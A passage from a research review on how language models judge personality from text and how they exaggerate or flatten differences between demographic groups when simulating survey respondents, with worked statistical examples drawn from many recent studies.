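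Long interviews don't guarantee accurate judgments, though. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. When GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored these people directly, its scores barely correlated with their results on a ten-question personality test (−0.09 to 0.16). Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their interview questions, which were often about stressful events, revealed less about personality than the free-flowing talk in the study by Wright and colleagues. The personality test was also crude, but that can't be the whole explanation, because other models did much better against the same test results.

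Those other models had learned from examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini (trained it further) on interviews paired with the speakers' real scores, then tested it on the 20% of people they had held back. The correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness, about 0.4 for neuroticism, and slightly negative for openness.

These are the highest figures in this literature, but there is reason to doubt them. The 518 people came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured or traumatised adults, students, and other adults, and each study had its own questions. If the groups differed in their average scores, a model could do well by recognising a firefighter and predicting what firefighters usually score, which would be stereotyping even if the averages were right. Correlations within each group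 would show how much of the accuracy remains without those group differences.

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found in a large sample that untrained models did worst and fine-tuned ones best. Questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones, because the answers contained more that was relevant to it. When the researchers trained models to predict evaluations of the answers instead of people's ratings of their own personalities, the predictions correlated with those evaluations at 0.83 on average. So models can learn to judge very accurately what a text conveys. Much of the remaining difficulty may be that a short text doesn't convey how its writer sees themselves.

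The same pattern appears in conversations with chatbots. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 600 Americans talked to GPT-4. The chatbot's personality scores correlated with self-reports at about 0.45 on average when its task was to assess personality, and were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Most people use chatbots as assistants, so the higher figures probably overstate how accurately a model can judge its typical user.

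Some traits are also easier to detect than others in what people say. In *From direct scoring to cue integration*, Yang and Li (2026) showed 374 people in China a picture full of characters. They explained aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which they liked most and least. GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek 3.2 both reached a correlation of about 0.46 for extraversion, but neither got above 0.18 for any other trait. People choosing between characters in a social scene say a lot about how sociable they are, but they have less reason to mention their anxieties, especially at a workplace training session, where this study took place.

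Both models also had trouble with unusual people. The 38 participants who rated themselves least agreeable averaged 2.4 on a nine-point scale. GPT-5.4 rated them 6.8 and DeepSeek 6.7, while the average self-rating in the whole sample was 6.1. Any weak predictor misses extremes, but these models put some of the least agreeable people above average. Yang and Li call this a pull toward an "acceptable center". DeepSeek had the lower error on every trait partly because it stayed closer to that centre, so anyone who chose a model by error alone would have picked the one that was worse at recognising very anxious people.

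### Uneven accuracy across groups

A model can be equally good at ranking men and women within each group and still treat the two groups differently. In the data from Peters and Matz, women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did. The reported statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, compared with about 0.9 in both models' scores. The models also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted, although the self-reports showed no clear difference on these traits. Women reported more neuroticism than men, but the models' scores showed no difference.

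The models' errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, but the correlations with self-reports were about the same within each gender. An employer could therefore use these scores to compare men with other men about as accurately as women with other women, but ranking men and women together by agreeableness would unfairly favour women. Peters and Matz can't tell whether the larger errors come from bias in the models or from differences in how men and women write on Facebook.

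The errors showed less of a pattern by age. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, and GPT-4's errors didn't differ by age. "Older" here means the older half of a group whose average age was 24, so the study provides almost no evidence about pensioners. Wright and colleagues didn't test for differences by age, gender or race in their newer, more successful study.

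Models also vary in how well they guess demographic facts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the X (formerly Twitter) usernames of 1,384 survey participants and let the models look up the accounts. GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates, and o3 recognised men's gender more reliably than women's.

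Accuracy was above 50% on nearly every question, which the researchers consider substantially better than chance. But the category "adult" covered ages 25 to 64, and the sample's median age was 33, so always answering "adult" would have been right more than half the time.

The researchers also created 48 fake accounts, and X suspended 21 of them. A suspended account showed only a name and a profile picture, yet the models still guessed the owner's age, gender, class and politics. They guessed gender and politics about as accurately as they did for the accounts whose posts they could read. With so few accounts this is only suggestive, but the models may have been judging people's politics by their names and faces even when they had posts to read.

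## How does training turn people into stereotypes?

When a model has little evidence about a person, it relies on what it has learned about similar people. That knowledge comes from text, which is a poor sample of people's lives, and later steps in training can narrow or exaggerate it. Researchers mostly have to infer how much each step contributes, because they can seldom change one step and hold the rest constant. Post-training is a partial exception, because developers of open models often release the versions from both before and after it, which researchers can compare.

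### What people bother to write down

People rarely write down what everyone takes for granted. The resulting mismatch between what is common in text and what is common in life is called *reporting bias*. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of "a person dying", which is more likely to appear in text than "a person breathing". Reporting bias presumably affects descriptions of groups too. An article about a blind man will mention his blindness more often than his everyday opinions, so a model learns far more about blindness than about the rest of blind people's lives.

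Reporting bias doesn't always lead to mistakes. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, notes that the phrase "green banana" is more likely in text than "yellow banana". Models still handle the colour of bananas well, because they can learn "yellow" and "banana" separately and combine them. They have more trouble with things they can't assemble from parts, such as whether a photo shows people before a game or before an exam. It isn't clear which of these cases describing people resembles. A model can probably infer that a blind man has a bank account, but it can't infer his views on immigration from his blindness.

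Some people write very little of the text that models are trained on. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) notes that few texts come from people who can't read a bar chart, because writing about that difficulty takes a fair amount of literacy. A model that plays such a person has to rely on what more literate people imagine. Language matters too. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), human-written responses for Bangladeshi personas got better ratings than model-written ones in every category. The paper points to the dominance of English in training data, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate that cause from others.

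### Insiders and outsiders

Text is also seldom labeled with who wrote it. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant may not mention that she is blind, so a model cannot learn from her review how blind people write. When a text does mention blindness, the writer may well be a doctor, a relative or a journalist. A model told to speak as a blind person could therefore imitate what sighted people write about blind people.

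*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, each gave 100 answers as a member of the group. One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, and two others were about political issues such as immigration or healthcare.

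The researchers removed giveaways such as "as a woman" and used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of insiders or outsiders. Each measure compared the answers' wording, their meaning or their positions on a five-point scale. For the question about life in America, using six measures on four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

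On the two political questions, the models' answers were closer to those of outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision whose views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me", which is probably not how many blind people would explain their views on border policy.

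*Large language models cannot replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also found that outsiders overestimated how hard life is for members of a racial or gender group, compared with what members said themselves. The models overestimated it even more.

These results don't show that models generally answer like outsiders. For many groups, insiders' and outsiders' answers hardly differed, so it means little that a model's answers were closer to one than the other. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, who are not among the groups that the models most consistently misportrayed. A few participants also seem to have used chatbots. One researcher read some of the answers and judged that 8 of the 100 outsiders writing as women probably had, compared with none of the 100 women. That would make the models' answers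 look slightly more like those of outsiders, though more men than outsiders writing as men seemed to have used chatbots.

The researchers also can't establish that outsiders' text caused the resemblance, because they didn't examine the training data. They suggest that White people rarely remark on their own race, while others write a great deal about non-binary and blind people. One of their experiments tests the explanation indirectly. People's names often appear beside things they wrote themselves, so a name should lead the model to draw more on insiders' text than a label does. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre", for example, the answers usually moved closer to those of real Black men. But names helped less for White men and women. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because if outsiders write most of the text that contains the label "White", avoiding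 the label should have helped there too.

Other evidence fits the idea that models learn what people believe about each other. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes research on risky decisions in which models matched people's expectations of others more closely than what individuals actually did. People tend to think others are more rational than themselves, and the models may have absorbed that belief.

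*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared self-descriptions that models wrote for personas of different genders. The descriptions for non-binary personas contained the most words that marked the persona as a member of a group, and they varied much less in meaning than the descriptions for men. One would expect this if writers treat men as the default and mention gender mainly when describing anyone else.

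### What prediction keeps and what it loses

Wang and colleagues also blame the training objective. They argue that rewarding a model for predicting likely text leads it to neglect the less common views within a group. This is only partly right, as a simple example shows.

Suppose that 55% of the farmers in a region oppose a new wind farm, 30% support it and 15% don't mind, and that the training text reflects these shares accurately. Training minimises the model's average surprisal, −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the real share of each answer and *q* is the probability the model gives it. The average surprisal is 0.97 if the model's probabilities match the real shares, and 1.38 if the model overrates the majority view and gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Because 0.97 is the lowest possible value, the objective penalises a model for underrating the minority views.

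The minority can still disappear when someone turns the probabilities into answers. If a researcher always takes the most likely answer, all 100 simulated farmers will oppose the wind farm. Many systems instead draw answers at random, with a setting called *temperature* that controls how strongly the draw favours likely answers. At temperature *T*, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

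| View of the wind farm | Real farmers, and temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Most likely answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| Support | 30% | 22% | 0% |
| Don't mind | 15% | 5% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which shouldn't distort how often a model gives each answer. Yet all four models gave less varied answers than real people on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

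For example, the models' answers about being non-binary kept returning to how hard it is when people ignore your pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they". Another looked male, was happy with any pronoun, and described an experience much like that of a man who isn't non-binary.

The training text may already flatten people into stereotypes. If nine in ten articles about farmers and wind farms describe angry opponents, but a smaller share of farmers feel that way, a model that predicts those articles perfectly will overestimate how many farmers are angry opponents. Post-training may also contribute to the flattening. The method of choosing answers can't explain it, and neither can the training objective alone.

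### What sets a group apart

Flattening makes farmers too alike, but it doesn't explain why a model would make them too different from everyone else. One possible reason is that people, and perhaps models, give too much weight to whatever distinguishes a group. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, borrow a definition of this from economics. A trait is *representative* of a group if it has a high likelihood ratio:

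P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so it is more than five times as common among them. Other hair colours are only about 0.9 times as common among people of Irish descent as they are worldwide, even though nine in ten people of Irish descent have one. Someone who pictures a typical Irish person with red hair has mistaken a distinctive trait for a common one.

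For answers on a scale, there is a formula for how far such thinking exaggerates a real difference:

predicted mean of A = (1 + *g*) × true mean of A − *g* × true mean of B

If *g* is 0, the prediction is accurate. If the true means are 6 for A and 4 for B, and *g* is 0.5, the prediction for A is 1.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the prediction for B is 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 3. The predicted gap is 4, twice the true gap of 2. Researchers call this the *kernel-of-truth* model of stereotypes, because the exaggeration starts from a real difference. If the two true means are equal, the formula gives no error for any *g*, so it can't explain stereotypes that have no basis in fact.

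Jeoung and colleagues applied the formula to ten questions from a long-running US election survey. Democrats and Republicans had stated their own positions, and respondents had also placed each party. The researchers asked six models to place the parties too. The average *g* was 0.44 for people and higher for every model, from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. On a seven-point scale from government to private health insurance, Democrats' own positions averaged 3.1 and Republicans' averaged 4.9. Respondents placed the parties at 2.9 and 5.1, while GPT-3.5 placed them at 2.3 and 6.9.

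The averages should be read with some caution because *g* becomes unstable when the real gap is small. For example, Democrats and Republicans differed by only 0.27 points on women's rights, and people's *g* on that question was 3.26. Without that question and the one on abortion, people's average would be about zero.

The question was also ambiguous. It asked where "the Democratic Party" stands, which could mean its politicians, who may well hold stronger views than its voters. Some of the apparent exaggeration could be accurate. But people answered the same question, so the ambiguity doesn't explain why the models' answers were more extreme than theirs.

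Even if the models do exaggerate, they may not be overweighting distinctive traits. Political text comes largely from people with strong opinions, and a model that learned from it could produce a high *g* for that reason alone. The researchers' more direct test divides each error by how distinctive the group's answers are, but it doesn't check the theory's prediction that errors grow as the answers become more distinctive.

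### What post-training changes

The best evidence on post-training comes from comparing models before and after it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers on subjects from politics to moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. They asked 45 models to predict what share of a population would choose each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every answer an equal share scores 0. The basic formula is

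100 × (1 − distance from prediction to real shares / distance from equal shares to real shares)

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. The overconfident model of the farmers, with its 90%, 7% and 3%, would score about −62. The researchers adjust the formula slightly, so that questions with nearly equal shares don't produce wild scores.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Larger models generally did better, so the newest ones may well score higher.

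Hu and colleagues then compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above around 0.8 tuning lowered scores. The wind farm question would be at 0.89 on the disagreement scale, so tuning would probably make a model worse at predicting the farmers' answers.

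The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over many questions, and single questions surely vary more. Hu and colleagues also measured the two kinds of model differently, reading the untuned models' probabilities directly and asking the tuned models to write down percentages. They had found that written percentages worked best for tuned models, so the method should have favoured those models, which makes their losses on divisive questions more convincing.

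The researchers attribute this to a difference in what the two stages of training reward. Predicting text penalises a model for missing any answer that people give. Post-training often rewards the answers that human judges score highest, so a model can do well by giving one good answer every time. That is desirable in an assistant but not in a simulated population. In their statistical analysis, tuning still helped overall, with a loss of 1.74 points from the narrower range of answers and a gain of 6.46 from other effects, probably a better grasp of the instructions.

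Post-training may also make it harder for models to portray people with unpopular traits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −9 when simulating people's answers to a questionnaire about manipulativeness and cynicism, worse than if it had given every answer an equal share. The other four models in the top five scored even lower. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be harmless makes it harder for the model to play someone who isn't.

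SimBench mostly shows how tuning affects the spread of answers. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most useful study of the differences between groups. It tested 11 open models, before and after instruction tuning, on tasks such as rating how offensive Reddit comments are. Each model rated the comments with no description of a rater and then as a member of a group, such as a Black person or a woman. The researchers compared its ratings with those of real members of that group.

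Before tuning, telling the model to answer as a member of a group made its ratings more like that group's, and this was true for every group. After tuning, the instruction still helped for White people and men, but it made the model's ratings less like those of Black people, Asian people and women than if it had been given no description.

The shifts that the researchers report for each group imply the following gaps in average offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

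| Gap | Real raters | Models before tuning | Models after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |

Untuned models reproduced the gap between Black and White raters almost exactly, while tuned models made it about 50% larger. Real men and women gave practically the same ratings, so the models' gender gap is an unfounded stereotype, and tuning more than doubled it.

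Untuned models started out rating comments as too offensive, and describing a rater usually lowered their ratings, so part of their improvement had nothing to do with the rater's group. Tuned models were also considerably closer to human ratings overall. When rating the politeness of emails, both kinds of model got the order of Black and White raters wrong. These results therefore don't establish that only untuned models understand groups.

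Jeoung and colleagues made a similar but much smaller comparison. The chat and untuned versions of Llama 2 70B placed the parties in exactly the same positions in 40% of cases. In another 25%, the untuned version exaggerated the Republican position less. These results support the same conclusion, but they come from only one model and ten questions.

It isn't known what in post-training causes the exaggeration. One clue comes from *reward models*, which developers train on people's preferences and use to score another model's answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that some of them give higher scores to more common words, even after accounting for how positive the words are. If the same were true of whole descriptions, post-training would favour familiar descriptions of people over unusual ones. But the experiment tested only single words, so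 this is a guess.

### When models learn from models

A stereotype could also grow over several generations of models. For example, if a model describes farmers as opponents of wind farms and people publish or repeat the description, the next model could learn from it.

In the worst case, this could happen quickly. Suppose a model answers the farmer question at temperature 0.5, so that 73% of its simulated farmers are opponents, and a second model learns only from those answers. If the second model also answers at temperature 0.5, the share of opponents rises to 91%, and farmers who don't mind almost disappear. Real training data still contains plenty of human writing, which would slow the process or perhaps stop it.

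Some participants in the study by Wang and colleagues apparently passed off model-written text as their own. The paper cites an estimate that language models wrote about 30% of answers from online crowdworkers, though Wang and colleagues found less than 10% in every set of answers they checked. Such answers can then enter datasets as human opinions.

*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (Cadei and Internò, 2025) also cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which repeatedly training models on model-written text made rare cases disappear. This is another form of the loss of minority answers, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of it happens when model-written text is only part of the training data.

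Cadei and Internò conjecture that the loop also makes models more eager to please. They collected Big Five scores from personality questionnaires that other researchers had given to 31 models released between 2019 and 2025. They combined the five traits into a single score for social desirability, which rose by about 0.047 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer models scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism.

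The data do show the trend, but it is weak evidence for a feedback loop. The score oddly counts extraversion as undesirable, and it measures how models answer about themselves, not how they portray others. Developers have also worked hard to make chatbots pleasant, which could produce the same trend even if no model had trained on another's output.

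## Do models exaggerate the differences between groups or flatten them?

Models often do both at once, though the balance depends on the model, the question and how researchers ask for answers. The two errors are easy to confuse because both can make group membership look more important than it is. *Over-determination* occurs when group membership explains a larger share of the variation in a model's answers than in real people's answers.

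### How a group comes to explain too much

Suppose eight people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. The four people in group A answer 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the four in group B answer 3, 4, 6 and 7. The group averages are 4 and 5, and the overall average is 4.5.

Statisticians split the variation in these answers into two parts. The part between groups depends on how far each group's average is from the overall average. Both group averages are 0.5 away, so the eight people contribute 8 × 0.5² = 2. The part within groups depends on how far each person is from their own group's average. In group A, these distances are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Group B also contributes 10. Group membership therefore explains 2 / (2 + 20), or 9%, of the variation. This share is called eta-squared (η²).

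The table repeats the sums for two imaginary models that answer on behalf of the same people.

| | Group A | Group B | Between groups | Within groups | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 8 × 0.5² = 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 / 22 = 9% |
| First model | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 8 × 0.5² = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 / 6 = 33% |
| Second model | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 8 × 1.5² = 18 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 18 / 22 = 82% |

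The first model gets the gap between the groups exactly right but makes the members of each group too alike. As a result, group explains more than three times as much of the variance as it should. The second model makes members too alike and also triples the gap. Flattening alone can therefore produce over-determination, so a high η² doesn't prove that a model has exaggerated the difference between groups.

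For two groups of equal size, the formula is

η² = *d*² / (*d*² + 4*s*²)

where *d* is the gap between the group averages and *s* is the standard deviation within each group. Only the ratio of *d* to *s* matters, so halving the spread has the same effect as doubling the gap.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the gap between groups and the spread within them separately. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. In all seven combinations of model and survey, the models made the gap between Democrats and Republicans 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as it was among real people, and reduced the spread within each party to 41–91% of the real spread. As a result, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among real people.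 Chance can't account for this, because the same comparison between two samples of real people gave ratios of at most 1.2.

The mix of errors varied by model. On one survey, the open model Qwen3.8 made the gap 1.8 times too wide but kept 91% of the spread, so its over-determination came mostly from exaggeration. On the same survey, GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, more than doubled the gap and lost more than half of the spread, so the two errors contributed about equally. Its answers on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. This model was the most extreme of the three, but it took only one of the surveys and answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

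### Imaginary disagreements about banks

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked for over-determination on a wider range of topics. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on the profiles of about 100 respondents per question. They asked the models for the person's answer and, in a separate prompt, for the probability of each possible answer.

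Their *stereotyping index* is η² for the model minus η² for real people. In the example above, the first model would score 0.24 and the second 0.73. The index treats answers as numbers, which doesn't suit a question whose options are "most people can be trusted", "can't be too careful" and "depends". So the researchers also used Cramér's V, which compares how often each group picks each answer with how often it would if group membership made no difference. It runs from 0 to 1, and the order of the answers doesn't matter.

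The most striking exaggerations involve politics. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers about whether men should earn the money and women look after the home, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models. The share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so anyone who relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude that Americans are sharply divided over banks along political lines.

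Most results were much less extreme. The median index was between 0.03 and 0.10 on the American survey. On the World Values Survey it was between 0.03 and 0.14, excluding a run in which the smaller Llama model mostly failed to give usable answers. Cramér's V gave similar results, with a median excess of about 0.15 for Sonnet on both surveys.

These medians may partly be an artifact of sample size. Chen and colleagues calculated η² for real people from the full surveys but calculated the models' η² from about 100 respondents per question, and small samples make groups look more different than they are. If 100 people in seven political categories answered completely at random, politics would still explain about 6% of the variation on average. The paper describes no correction for this, and small samples also inflate Cramér's V. But sample size can't explain the result for banks, and Bang and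 colleagues found over-determination with human and simulated samples of the same size.

Over-determination matters to anyone who uses simulated people to choose an audience. For example, a campaign might want to know which age group cares most about corruption. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the share of each group that gave answers at the high end of the scale. When Sonnet gave single answers, it made errors of three kinds:

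- The gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.
- It put the wrong group at the top in 50% of American cases and 72% of World Values Survey cases.
- In 28% of World Values Survey cases, it invented a division, with a gap of at least 25 percentage points where real groups differed by 10 or less. Haiku and the larger Llama model reached 41%.

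In one example of an invented division, simulated people with different levels of education differed by 74 points on whether people should provide for themselves or the government should take more responsibility. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points.

The figures for how often the model chose the wrong group probably make it look worse than it is. A sample of 100 real people would often put the wrong group at the top too, especially when the groups barely differ, and in those cases the mistake does little harm. The divisions the model invented are more worrying, because a campaign could spend a lot of money responding to an invented difference of 74 points.

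Relying heavily on demographics didn't help the models predict individuals either. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table of the most common answers among real people with similar demographics. The table was right 59% of the time on the American survey, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17–25% of the time when they gave single answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the table requires real answers to the same question, and someone who has those may not need a simulation.

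### Pulled toward the group

A chatbot that receives a user's profile might give the user the opinions of a typical member of their group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven models, using 55 questions from the World Values Survey and 1,000 of its respondents.

Each model answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, it had no information about the user. In the second, it had a profile with details such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it had a conversation of up to five turns in which someone with that profile asked for advice about a career or investments. GPT-5 wrote the user's side of these conversations.

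The researchers then compared the answers with the *group centroid*, which here is the set of a demographic group's median answers to each question. The *homogenization rate* is the percentage of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group centroid than the person's own answers are. For example, a person counts toward the rate if their real answers are 10 units from the centroid of their age group and the model's answers for them are 7 units away.

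To find a human baseline, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group. The rate was then about 50%, as expected, because either of two random people is equally likely to be more typical.

Two other measures separate the errors. The *variance ratio* divides the spread of the model's answers within a group by the real spread, so a value below 1 means flattening. *Bias amplification* divides the distance between groups in the model's answers by the real distance, so a value above 1 means exaggeration and a value below 1 means compression. In the earlier example, both imaginary models have a variance ratio of 0.45, but the first has a bias amplification of 1 and the second has a bias amplification of 3.

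| Model | Homogenization rate with profile | Homogenization rate with dialogue | Variance ratio with profile | Bias amplification with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| QwQ 32B | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
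| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.57 | 1.46 |

When given a profile, GPT-5.1 produced answers that were closer to the group centroid than the person's own answers were for 80.8% of users. It heavily flattened the variation within groups but did not exaggerate the differences between them. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen2.5 models flattened the variation within groups and exaggerated the differences between them. The smallest Llama model also flattened the variation within groups, but it made the groups too similar to each other.

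A high rate could just mean that a model gives everyone bland answers. To check this, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real labels gave a higher rate than at least 95% of the shuffled ones on all six demographic traits. So these models' answers were drawn toward the user's own group in particular. The published test scores show that this excess is very unlikely to be chance, but not how large it is, so blandness could still account for much of the 80.8%.

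Profiles also made most models' answers more accurate. For each user, the researchers correlated the model's 55 answers with the user's real ones. GPT-5.1's average correlation was 0.584 without a profile and 0.613 with one. Llama 3.1 70B improved the most, from 0.336 to 0.605. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models achieve this accuracy by stereotyping people.

In the dialogue condition, GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the individual user's. Its homogenization rate fell to 32.4%, but its correlation with the user's real answers also fell, to 0.539 after career advice and 0.574 after investment advice. Both correlations were lower than when the model had no information about the user.

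That isn't surprising, because GPT-5 wrote the user's lines from the demographic profile. It invented any other personal details, so they couldn't have revealed the real respondent's values. The length of the conversation also mattered. In a smaller test on career advice, GPT-5.1's rate was above 80% after one and three turns, then fell to 24% after five. Qwen2.5 72B's rate was still 73% after five turns.

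The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models gave answers further from the group centroids when they had these conversations than when they had a profile. This makes it less likely that the main result is a quirk of GPT-5's writing, but the comparison still measures only distance from the group, so it doesn't show how close the answers are to the person.

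### When a good guess looks like a stereotype

A high homogenization rate isn't always a fault, because giving every member of a group the same answer can be the most accurate way to guess. Suppose you know only that someone belongs to group A, whose members answered 2, 3, 5 and 6. If you guess 4, you will miss by 1.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 if you copy the answer of another random member. The best guess is 4 for every member, even though nobody in the group gave that answer.

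A model that followed this strategy on every question would have a homogenization rate of nearly 100%. The human baseline of 50% is the rate a model would get by copying another member's answers, which is a worse way to predict anyone. So if the task is to predict individuals from demographics alone, 80.8% is not evidence that GPT-5.1 did it badly. The permutation tests don't change this, since a good predictor's answers would also be close to those of the right group. The larger Llama and Qwen models had higher rates than the smaller ones, but this is not clearly a flaw either, because they may have made better use of the profile.

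The same logic applies when the answers are categories. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove that a model has the best chance of matching an unknown person's answer if it always gives the most common one. If a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of people hold opinion *i*, and the model gives that opinion with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of a match is Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* *q<sub>i</sub>*. This cannot exceed the largest *p<sub>i</sub>*, and it equals that value when the model always gives the most common opinion. In the earlier example, where 55% of farmers oppose a wind farm, 30% support it and 15% don't mind, a model that always answers "oppose" is right 55% of the time. A model that gives the three answers in their true proportions is right only 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 41.5% of the time.

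Li and colleagues suggest that this explains why trained models give such uniform answers. That is doubtful for the first stage of training, which rewards a model for matching the true proportions. But the proof does apply when a prompt asks for one answer, as Chen and colleagues' prompt did by telling the model to "predict how this specific person would answer".

Much of the flattening comes from users who collect hundreds of a model's best guesses and treat them as a population. The clearest evidence comes from *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), which put 84 political questions to GPT-4o-mini in two ways. The first method asked the model to answer as a member of a group, such as very liberal white women, and repeated the request 20 times. The second asked once for the percentage of the group that would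 choose each answer. On average, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.423 lower than among real people with the first method and 0.042 higher with the second. The model could estimate fairly well how much people disagree, but the first prompt gave it no way to express that in a single answer.

A model that makes its best guess about each person can even exaggerate the difference between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another favour a policy, the best guess is "in favour" for everyone in the first group and "against" for everyone in the second, which turns a real gap of 10 points into one of 100. Some of the invented divisions in Chen and colleagues' test may have arisen this way.

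But the prompt doesn't explain all of the exaggeration. When Chen and colleagues asked Sonnet for probabilities, which allowed its answers to reflect disagreement within a group, its median stereotyping index was still about 0.10 on both surveys. Bang and colleagues sampled answers from the probabilities their two open models assigned, and the gap between the parties was still 1.4 to 1.8 times too wide. A model with an accurate representation of the parties would have got the gap right with either method, so this exaggeration comes from the model.

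Stereotyping, as defined earlier, means disregarding evidence about the person, and a model that has only demographics has no such evidence to disregard. A chatbot that makes a guess based on demographics but is ready to revise it when the user says more isn't stereotyping anyone. A model that had a lot of information about someone, such as a digital twin, would be harder to excuse if it still gave the group's answers.

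In one test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 notes about the person alongside the profile. The notes imitated a chatbot's memory, such as "this user strongly values family", and were based on the person's own survey answers. With the notes, the model's homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the model may have used the notes as further clues to the user's group.

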